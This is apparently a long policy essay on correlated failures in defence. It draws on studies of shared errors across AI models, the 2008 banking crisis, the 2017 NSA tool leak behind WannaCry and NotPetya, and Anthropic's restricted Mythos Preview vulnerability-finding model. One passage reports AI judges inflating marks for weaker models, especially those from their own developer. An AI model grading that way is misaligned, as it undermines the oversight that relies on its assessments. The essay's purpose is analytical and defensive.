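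A single specification is weak evidence, and this one has been public for 40 years, so some of the models may have been trained on it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. They dropped problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative, and discarded programs that failed basic checks. On average, 88% of the remaining programs solved their problem completely. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five to 91%.

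Those votes achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement that independence would have given. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the wording of the request hardly helped at all. The best pairing, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three versions and 69% with five, so it matters a good deal which models are paired. But GPT-OSS on its own solved 98% of problems, more than the 97% solved by the most reliable pairing.

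Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same reasoning error. Someone who compares only which tests the programs fail can therefore miss a weakness they share.

### Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

Programs are a special case, and defenders also use AI to judge emails, alerts and documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of how models err. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so guessing would have made them agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options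 per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

On the first leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared maker. Two models from the same company agreed in their errors about two percentage points more often, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about five points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company or architecture had a larger effect than on the first, at seven or eight points. On both, more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues mention that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

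Smaller studies from 2026 mostly also found that different models make similar errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), models from four families answered questions about 300 writing systems and leaned towards the same errors to almost the same degree. The paper attributes this to their having all learned from the same web. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) is a partial counterexample, because it sorted mistakes by type and found clear differences, with one model weaker at logic and another at arithmetic. But models that make different types of mistakes can still fail on the same questions, which matters more to a defender.

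Studies disagree on whether the overlap grows with capability. Kim and colleagues found that it does, but Nogueira and colleagues found that, for programs, the failures of stronger models resembled those of other models less. They attribute this to weak models all making the same simple errors, which strong ones avoid. The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether models fail the same tests. Part of the agreement among accurate models may come from faulty questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 science questions, reports one question where every model chose D and the official answer was B. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining "errors". Neither of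 the two larger studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

Joint failures can become rarer even as models' errors become more correlated. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions, independently, are both wrong on 9%. Two better models that are each wrong on 5% of questions, always the same ones, are both wrong on 5%. Defenders with better models may therefore be safer overall, even though adding a second model helps them less and less.

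### Choosing different suppliers

If a hospital and its neighbour buy their AI email filters from different companies, they are protected against some common causes of failure but not others. An outage at one supplier, a loss of its passwords or a faulty update like CrowdStrike's will not affect the other supplier's filter, as long as the two suppliers are as separate as they look. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had publicly stated any connection.

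Using different suppliers protects much less against an email that is hard for AI models in general. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two companies can be separate in ownership, management and staff and still have trained on much the same public text and code. Industry standards define independent checking by organisation, which used to be a fair proxy for independent errors. Ghanem proposes measuring the errors instead. Suppose one AI writes code and another reviews it. If the reviewer misses 10% of flaws that somebody planted separately, but 30% of the flaws the first AI made itself, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and a ratio below 1 would put the pair in Littlewood and Miller's favourable region. Ghanem acknowledges that no one has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing together.

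The gain also depends on how defenders combine their tools. If one organisation runs two filters in series and blocks whatever either flags, the second filter never lets more through and usually lets less through, but it adds false alarms. If ten hospitals have one filter each, using different suppliers only makes it less likely that all ten are breached at once. A hospital that chooses the second-best filter for variety bears the full loss of protection itself, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours, so hospitals left to themselves will probably converge on the market leader.

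Using a different kind of check would probably reduce overlap more. Ghanem recommends conventional programs that apply fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, because neither is trained on the text that the models learned from. These checks cover only the faults that someone has written a rule or theorem for, and a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

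A licensing authority that used AI models to assess other AI models would face the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers. Each model gave weaker models higher marks than they deserved, especially models from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

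## Banks before 2008: diversification that made joint failure likelier

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, each bank lowered its own risk by spreading its money over more kinds of asset. As they all did this, their holdings became more alike, and the banks became more likely to fail at the same time. Hospitals that all choose the leading email filter are in much the same position.

### How banks grew alike

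In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, describes two ways banks diversified. One was to sell loans instead of keeping them. A bank bundled its mortgages with thousands of others and sold slices of the bundle to other banks, insurers and investment funds. It could also buy a credit default swap, which pays out if a borrower defaults. This made each bank less dependent on its own borrowers but left many banks dependent on the same housing market.

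Banks also diversified by entering new lines of business. Whenever one kind of trading earned high returns, the whole industry moved into it. Regulation made banks more alike too, because the international Basel II rules relied on credit ratings and banks measured their risks with similar models. From 2004 to 2007, the average correlation between the returns of large banks, insurers and hedge funds was above 0.9, where 1 means moving in perfect step. That figure probably overstates how similar their holdings were, because a boom lifts most investments together.

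Wagner and Nijskens, in *Credit risk transfer activities and systemic risk*, examined the effect of passing on loans more directly by studying banks that began to trade credit default swaps or to sell bundles of company loans before the crisis. After a bank first did either, its share price moved more strongly with the market. (Economists call this sensitivity "beta", which is unrelated to the beta factor for generators.) The banks had become less risky individually but added more to the risk of the system.

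### September 2008

The crisis began with losses on American "sub-prime" mortgages, loans to people with weak credit records. Haldane calls this shock rather modest by the standards of global finance. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Traders believed it was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. The net payouts came to only about $5 billion, but nobody knew that at the time. Banks hoarded cash because they could not tell which other banks were safe to lend to.

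The panic reached institutions that had no dealings with Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund (a supposedly safe place to keep cash), had bought Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, investors then pulled out of funds that held no Lehman debt, fearing that other investors would get out first. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told the commission that 12 of the country's 13 most important financial firms were at risk of failing within a week or two (Insurance Journal, 2011). By April 2009, governments and central banks had committed more than £5 trillion in support.

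In the decade before the crisis, the banking system survived oil-price shocks, wars and the collapse of internet shares. No single authority ran the banks, yet they failed rarely and nearly all at once, as critics expect centrally controlled systems to fail.

### Two banks and two assets

Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, used a small model to show how diversification can make joint failure more likely. Take two assets whose values next year, X and Y, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 0.1, because it then can't repay what it owes.

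If each bank holds one asset, each fails with probability 10%, and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Suppose instead that each bank holds half of each asset. Its holdings are worth (X + Y)/2, so it fails when X + Y is below 0.2. If we draw every combination of X and Y as a point in a square with sides of 1, the failures fill a triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.2. The triangle's area is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.02, so each bank fails with probability 2%, down from 10%. But the two banks have identical holdings and always fail together, so the chance of a joint failure rises from 1% to 2%.

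Sharing usually helps. If X is 0.05 and Y is 0.6, the first bank would fail on its own, but with shared holdings both banks have 0.325 and survive. If X is 0.03 and Y is 0.15, however, only the first bank would fail without sharing, but with sharing both have 0.09 and fail.

With separate holdings, exactly one bank fails 18% of the time. Sharing saves that bank in 17 of those 18 percentage points and brings down the other bank too in the remaining one. If a single failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs *C*, sharing saves 0.17 on average and adds 0.01 × (*C* − 1). Sharing therefore does more harm than good only if *C* − 1 is more than 17, which means a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one.

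That condition is hard to meet. If the harms simply added up, *C* would be 2 and sharing would be a much better choice. The break-even value of *C* also rises as the banks become safer. For banks that fail when their holdings are worth less than 0.01, a joint failure would have to do 198 times as much harm as a single one.

The banks can also swap only part of their holdings. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, give formulas for this case, which produce the following figures when *C* is 18:

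| Share of its asset each bank swaps | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail | Expected harm (a single failure = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.25% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0.36 |

The first part of the swap brings most of the benefit and little of the extra joint risk. In this example, swapping about a fifth is best, and lowers expected harm by roughly a quarter compared with either no sharing or complete sharing. Complete sharing is best only if a joint failure does no more harm than two separate ones, and no sharing is best only if a joint failure does more than 82 times as much harm as a single one. Wagner reaches a similar general conclusion, that once a systemic crisis does harm of its own, full diversification is no longer ideal and the best amount may be very low.

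Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but dispute the lesson. Banks and regulators commonly judge risk by *value at risk*, the loss that a bank has only some small probability of exceeding, and by that measure diversification usually makes the banks look safer. They also point out that the two banks' combined value has the same 2% chance of falling below 0.2 whether or not they share equally. This is true, because swapping assets does not change their total value. But it matters only if society cares about the total loss and not about how many banks survive. A surviving bank can go on lending and take over the failed bank's customers. Haldane also thought the crisis had shown that value at risk was a poor guide to an institution's robustness.

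### The regulator's dilemma

A bank choosing its investments considers the losses from its own failure, but other people bear most of the extra losses when many banks fail together. In *Diversification disasters*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) modelled this conflict for institutions that can pool their risks. They found that institutions can benefit from pooling more risk than is best for society, which would be better off with less sharing and a lower chance of massive collapses. The size of this gap depends on the kind of risk, especially on how likely very large losses are.

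Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) examined the regulator's problem in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their model, several banks divide their money among several assets, and the cost to society rises faster than the number of banks that fail. A regulator who makes each bank as safe as possible pushes them all towards the same mix of assets, which is a mistake if joint failures are costly enough. They suggest that regulators encourage "diverse diversification", in which every bank spreads its risks but no two do so in the same way.

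If the example had two more assets, C and D, one bank could hold half each of A and B, and the other half each of C and D. Each bank would still have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, but both would fail together only once in 2,500 years. Both risks are lower than when each bank holds a single asset. If both banks instead spread their money evenly over all four assets, each would fail only about once in 940 years, but they would always fail together. Diverse diversification therefore makes joint failure less likely, but each bank fails more often than it would if both held all four assets. It also requires enough assets that are really independent, and in 2008 many investments that had looked different lost value together.

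### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

In Wagner's model, banks fail together because they own the same assets. Banks can also fail by contagion, because they owe each other money. A staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls this a "chain reaction".

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows when lending between banks stops a chain reaction and when it causes one. All banks in the model are the same size. Each must pay its depositors and other senior creditors before it repays other banks, and whatever is left after those senior payments is its spare cash. When one bank suffers a loss, the effect of this lending depends on whether the loss is larger than the banks' combined spare cash.

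Suppose ten banks each have one unit of spare cash, and the debts between them are large. If every bank has lent equally to every other and one loses eight units, that bank fails, but the other nine split the loss and survive. If the banks form a ring, in which each has borrowed from only one other, the loss falls on a single lender, which fails and passes most of it on to the next. For losses below ten units, the fully linked network is the safest and the ring is the most dangerous.

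If the loss is 12 units, the ten banks' spare cash can't cover it, and all ten fail in the fully linked network, which is then as fragile as the ring. Two groups of five with no loans between them would do better, because only the five banks in the affected group would fail. The depositors and other senior creditors of the bank that made the loss would bear part of it, and the other group would lose nothing.

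But after a loss of eight units, the two separate groups would lose five banks, while the fully linked network would lose one. The better design therefore depends on how often losses are large enough to exhaust every bank's reserves. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) found that diversification became harmful in their models once only about 2% of shocks came from a distribution in which extreme losses are fairly common.

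This also explains why the quiet decade before 2007 was misleading. The links worked as insurance against small shocks, and people could reasonably take that as evidence that more links would make the system even safer.

### The same tools in every organisation

Organisations face a similar trade-off with AI defence. The ten hospitals in the earlier example each have their own combination of security tools and an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year. Suppose a new AI product lowers that chance to 2%, but any attack that gets past it at one hospital works at every hospital using it. A hospital that switches cuts its own risk by four-fifths whatever the others do, so all ten switch. The expected number of breaches falls from one a year to one every five years. However, all ten hospitals are now breached together about once in 50 years, which would practically never have happened before.

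The hospitals are right to switch unless a joint breach does more than about 50 times as much harm as a single breach, which is five times the harm of ten separate breaches. A joint breach could be that harmful if patients had nowhere else to go. This is less likely if the breach exposes records but leaves the wards running.

The parallel with Wagner's banks is imperfect, because mixing two assets makes a bank safer by averaging out its losses, whereas a hospital becomes safer because the new product is better. Banks' adoption of shared methods for managing risk is a closer match. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) argue in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that supervisors who spread "best practice" lead banks to make nearly identical assessments and then react to a shock in the same way. They trace the stock market crash of 1987 largely to investors who had all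 adopted a strategy of selling when prices fell. If organisations let the same AI model decide when to disconnect a supplier, one false alarm might likewise make thousands of them disconnect it within an hour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks had a central backstop. When the run on money market funds threatened to spread further, the US Treasury guaranteed the funds and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' assets, which slowed the run immediately. Timothy Geithner, later Treasury Secretary, told the inquiry that none of the biggest banks would have survived if the authorities had let the panic run its course. A distributed system with a shared weakness avoided total failure because a central body supported it. Central banks could provide this support because the banks lacked money and central banks can create it, but no institution can make stolen medical records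 secret again. A government could still prepare a partial substitute for this kind of support, such as spare computers and emergency staff, though it would need enough for many organisations at once.

A government backstop can also encourage banks to become more alike, which increases the need for the backstop. Goodhart and Wagner note that banks have a reason to take the same risks, because a government is more likely to rescue them if they all fail together. Managers are also less likely to be dismissed when their competitors have done just as badly. That probably applies to security managers too, since choosing the market leader is easy to defend after a breach that hit everyone.

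The banks' experience understates the danger in one respect, because nobody designed the shock of 2008 to bring down as many banks as possible. Short sellers, who profit when share prices fall, were the closest thing to attackers, and regulators temporarily banned them from betting against financial firms. Haldane notes that networks with a few highly connected hubs withstand random failures well but are vulnerable to an attacker who targets a hub. The 2% in the hospital example, like the failure rates of generators, would not hold against such an attacker.

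The comparison with banks also overstates the danger because the supplier of a shared tool can repair it for all its customers at once. Banks that wanted to get rid of bad mortgages in 2008 had to find buyers, and each sale lowered the price for the next seller. One hospital installing a software patch doesn't make it harder for another to install it. A popular product may also have its flaws found sooner, since more people report problems with it. But a supplier can also send a faulty update to all its customers, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, and a patch doesn't help organisations that attackers have already broken into. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first, and on how quickly attackers can use it against everyone.

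### What regulators changed

After the crisis, the international Basel III rules required banks to rely more on shareholders' money and less on borrowing. In Wagner's example, a bank that owes less can survive a larger fall in its assets, so it fails at a lower asset value. Halving that value from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the joint failure rate of two banks from 2% to 0.5%, even though the banks remain identical.

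Other reforms dealt with the links between banks. The US Dodd-Frank Act limited a large financial firm's exposure to any other single firm. Regulators also required traders to put many standard derivatives (contracts such as swaps) through central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if either defaults. Haldane had recommended this to replace a tangle of debts with one link per firm, but said the benefits depended on the central counterparty being secure. The reform reduced the risk of a chain reaction among many firms but made the system depend on a few institutions not failing.

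It is hard to measure how well all this has worked, because systemic crises are rare and governments usually step in before failures have run their course. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within three days of each other after large depositors fled, and the US authorities protected all their depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. The wider economy lost far less than in 2008, but similar banks could evidently still get into trouble together and need a central rescue.

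Goodhart and Wagner complained that Basel III did almost nothing to make banks less alike. Applying one set of rules to more kinds of institution can even make them more similar, because they all reach the rules' limits at the same time. VoxEU's *The paradox of perfect supervision* similarly argues that supervision since the crisis can raise systemic risk by synchronising how banks behave. A central authority that required every hospital to use the same approved AI defences could raise systemic risk in the same way.

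Goodhart and Wagner proposed that a bank should need more capital the more closely its profits or share price moved with those of other banks. They did not want regulators to tell banks what to invest in, and this rule would let each bank find the cheapest way to differ from the others. A cyber insurer could apply the same idea by charging more to customers who depend on the most widely used suppliers.

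## The stolen NSA hacking tools of 2017: a central store fails and spreads harm

Unlike the banking crisis of 2008, two worldwide computer attacks in 2017 began with a central body's failure, the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and computers, had found flaws in Microsoft's Windows and built tools to exploit them. It did not tell Microsoft, because a flaw is useless for spying once the software's maker has fixed it. The agency kept the flaw behind one powerful tool, EternalBlue, secret for more than five years, according to Wikipedia's article on the tool.

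The NSA held a dangerous capability that it meant to keep from others, as a gatekeeper for AI would, and it lost control of that capability. It was not a full central control regime, though, because it could not stop anyone else from looking for the same flaws.

### From the theft to the attacks

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools and, on 7 January 2017, announced an auction of dozens of them. The NSA had kept quiet for years about a critical flaw in Microsoft's software, but it privately warned the company after learning of the theft, according to anonymous Washington Post sources cited in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April, Good Friday, the Shadow Brokers published a large set of the tools, according to a report that day (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft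 Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*).

WannaCry struck four weeks later, on 12 May. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. The US government later blamed North Korea. *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Estimates of the worldwide cost reach $4 billion. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking any more devices.

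NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. It looked like ransomware, but its makers meant it to wipe computers, according to Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack*. By the end of the day it had hit more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and reached 64 other countries, according to New York Times figures cited in Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*. The British and US governments blamed Russia. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected, according to Fortune (2018).

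The White House spoke publicly of "billions of dollars" in damage across three continents (Insurance Journal, 2018) and estimated the total at $10 billion. The security firm ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If both figures were right, about $2 billion of the damage would have fallen outside Ukraine. Yet six multinational companies, among them Merck ($870 million), FedEx ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million), reported losses totaling almost $2.3 billion. ESET's figure probably describes Ukraine's share of infected machines better than its share of financial losses.

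### A permanent leak and mostly repairable damage

The NSA could not undo the leak, because anyone could copy the published tools and no one could recall the copies. A single theft therefore armed attackers with different aims. By September 2017, criminals had added EternalBlue to a program for robbing bank accounts. Blake Darché, a former NSA analyst quoted by CyberScoop, expected spies and criminals to keep using it for years. Two years after the leak, Joffre (2019), in *NSA 'EternalBlue' tool facilitates cyberattacks worldwide including U.S*, described attackers still using it, often against local governments with outdated software. Its role in the best-known case, in Baltimore, was later disputed.

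The leak may not have been the only way the tools got out. A hacking group called Buckeye also used the tool, probably after finding and adapting it. Spying tools have to run on other people's computers, where the targets may notice and copy them. A central store of such tools can therefore lose them gradually as well as all at once.

The damage was partial and mostly temporary. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed about 40 times as many computers as WannaCry affected, by the National Audit Office's count. Maersk lost nearly its entire global computer network to NotPetya, according to OODA Loop, and had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers, but it stayed in business. Wiped files that had no backup were lost permanently, and no payment could restore them.

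The National Health Service (NHS) in England has the most detailed public record of WannaCry's effects. The attack locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and urgent referrals for at least 139 patients with possible cancer. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. Four days after the attack, only two hospitals were still doing so, and after a week NHS England declared the incident over. No NHS body reported harm to a patient, although the National Audit Office notes that this relies on trusts using their normal reporting channels. No one seems to have investigated whether the delays harmed patients.

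The earlier hospital examples depended on how much worse a joint failure is than the same number of separate ones. In October 2016, a ransomware attack on a single trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, led to 2,800 cancelled appointments. WannaCry disrupted 80 trusts and cancelled about seven times as many appointments, or roughly 240 per trust. This joint failure therefore did less harm per trust than the separate one. Two attacks are too few for a firm comparison, and the NHS was lucky that WannaCry arrived on a Friday and that its kill switch ended the worst of it within hours. But 20 of the 25 acute hospital trusts it infected kept treating emergencies all weekend, so patients still had other hospitals to go to.

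### How a central failure became a common cause

In the engineers' terms from Fukushima, the theft was the root cause and Windows was the coupling factor. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The trusts were separate bodies that looked after their own computers, as distributed defence requires, but those computers shared a flaw that the NSA had known about for years before the trusts did.

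The NHS's central bodies knew about part of the problem but could not fix it. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, told trusts to install the patch. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act. The health department had no formal way to check which trusts had followed the alerts. Inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership bore no clear relation to whether WannaCry infected the trust.

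According to NHS Digital, properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out whether or not a trust had installed the patch. The attack disrupted 80 trusts, 46 of which had no reported infection. Some of these had shut down their own systems because no central advice had reached them in time, and others depended on data from an infected neighbour.

The patch largely stopped WannaCry on computers that had it installed. It was less reliable against NotPetya, which could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

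Microsoft's patch came without the kind of strong warning that might have made defenders install it sooner. The company's notice listed the flaws as "not used in exploits" and credited nobody with finding them, as Ullrich (2017) pointed out in *ETERNALBLUE*. One critic quoted by Packet Storm complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. A stronger warning would have told other attackers where to look, but the Shadow Brokers' auction had already made publication of the tools likely.

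The shared weakness was not entirely the NSA's fault. Jason Healey, who was defending an investment bank's network in 2003, recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) that similar self-spreading programs struck every few months at that time because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Those attacks needed no stolen government tools, and he cites an estimate that they caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

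Still, the NSA's silence probably made the 2017 attacks worse. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. If the NSA had reported the flaw as soon as it was found, XP would have received the fix through ordinary updates, and everyone else would have had five years to install it instead of two months.

### What a stolen AI capability would change

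An AI company or licensing authority that holds a dangerous model could suffer the same kind of loss. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that is very good at finding software flaws (Fortune (2026)). The harm from a theft depends first on whether defenders can patch against it. One patch closed the hole that EternalBlue used, but a stolen model could keep finding new holes after defenders had closed the old ones.

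Steve Blank writes in *Anthropic Mythos* that earlier leaks of state hacking tools were one-time disclosures, which defenders absorbed over a decade, whereas the new models change what people are able to do. Through most of 2025, reports of flaws found by AI came in single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, while Anthropic credits Mythos alone with thousands of serious ones. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws of all kinds doubled in 2026, and that half of those AI discovered could let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

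A stolen model would also supply labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers have long had more flaws available than people to exploit them. That shortage has protected many organisations that are slow to update their software. The Shadow Brokers gave criminals better tools but no extra people. A model that can carry out much of an attack would ease the shortage.

A thief's advantage over other attackers from a stolen capability may be short. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If anyone can soon obtain an equivalent model, a theft adds less harm, and restricting access to the original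 also brings less benefit.

Attackers can keep their advantage over victims for much longer. According to Healey, attackers now first exploit a newly disclosed flaw after about 3 hours, down from 10 months five years ago, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. At that pace, an organisation would have installed the March 2017 patch in mid-November, long after WannaCry and NotPetya.

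The third condition is whether the holder can warn defenders first. In 2017 the patch came out a month before the tools were published, partly because the thieves had advertised what they had. Someone who quietly copied a model's weights would give no such notice. The holder can use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone steals it, but this protects only the organisations that install the repairs, and only against the flaws the model finds. Some capabilities would take far longer to prepare for than a software flaw takes to patch. If a stolen model helped someone make a new pathogen, defenders would need to develop, produce and distribute a vaccine.

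### Which flaws should a government disclose?

After WannaCry, Microsoft compared the theft of the NSA's tools to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Fortune (2017) reported that some technology executives privately said the government was too willing to endanger the internet for the sake of its hacking tools. Officials replied that the US probably handled software flaws more carefully than any other country.

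The Obama administration had already set up a procedure for these decisions. The White House published its rules in November 2017 as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw must report it, name the affected products and recommend what to do. A board from many agencies then chooses between telling the software's maker and temporarily keeping the flaw secret for spying or police work. The rules favour disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

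Critics doubted that the procedure restrained the NSA in practice. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argued that the agency had seemingly followed it for EternalBlue only when it could no longer prevent the tool's release. The Open Technology Institute, which had long wanted to reform the "highly secretive process", welcomed the published rules (New America, *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter*, 2017). The NSA also runs the secretariat for the process, as Inside Privacy notes, so a major user of secret flaws helps to administer the decisions about them.

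Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that the government needs them against very capable opponents it might otherwise never detect (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Rivals would also keep theirs secret. *Crash (exploit) and burn* treats undisclosed flaws as a strategic resource in US-China competition (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025).

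Joyce's case is strongest when the store is secure and nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. AI makes it more likely that someone else will. If outsiders have a 5% chance each year of finding a particular flaw, it has a 77% chance of staying unknown to them for five years. If AI raises the yearly chance to 50%, that 77% falls to 3%, and a government that stays silent will usually leave its own citizens exposed to a flaw that others already know. Healey and Daniel (2026) also argue, in *After the Flood*, that the procedure must change because AI will find so many more flaws.

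Disclosing every flaw at once is also dangerous when attackers need hours to exploit them and defenders need months to repair them. In 2026 the US government responded with Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports experts' views that the programme's promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. If such a programme keeps a central list of unrepaired flaws, that list will also be worth stealing.

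## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a capability jump that faced all defenders at once

Defenders' head start in 2017 was partly luck, but in 2026 Anthropic tried to give them one deliberately. On 7 April it announced that it would not publicly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair their products before attackers had anything comparable.

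Anthropic had already used the model to find serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Project Glasswing combined central control with distributed defence. One company decided who could use a dangerous capability, and it used that power to help separate organisations protect themselves. But it could not stop other companies from building equally capable models, so it could only give defenders more time.

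### How big the jump was

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives models hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests could not determine its limit.

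A later version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It completed one of them, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do against an alert security team. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

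Some people doubted that the jump was large. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies suggesting that even small, freely available models can reproduce most of the analyses of flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. According to the research group Epoch AI, part of the disagreement arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills were very close to GPT-5.5's, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version. Analysing a flaw is also easier than carrying out a 32-step attack, so the studies in The Decoder and AISI's tests could both be right.

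Progress was also rapid before April. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, according to IAPS. It hardly matters to defenders whether capabilities jump or climb steadily if the change is too fast for them to adapt to.

### What the head start repaired

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, with more than 100 people contributing code, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Few of the 271 flaws would on their own have let an attacker take over the browser, because an attacker usually needs to chain several flaws to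 get through Firefox's layers of protection.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went far more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
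| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

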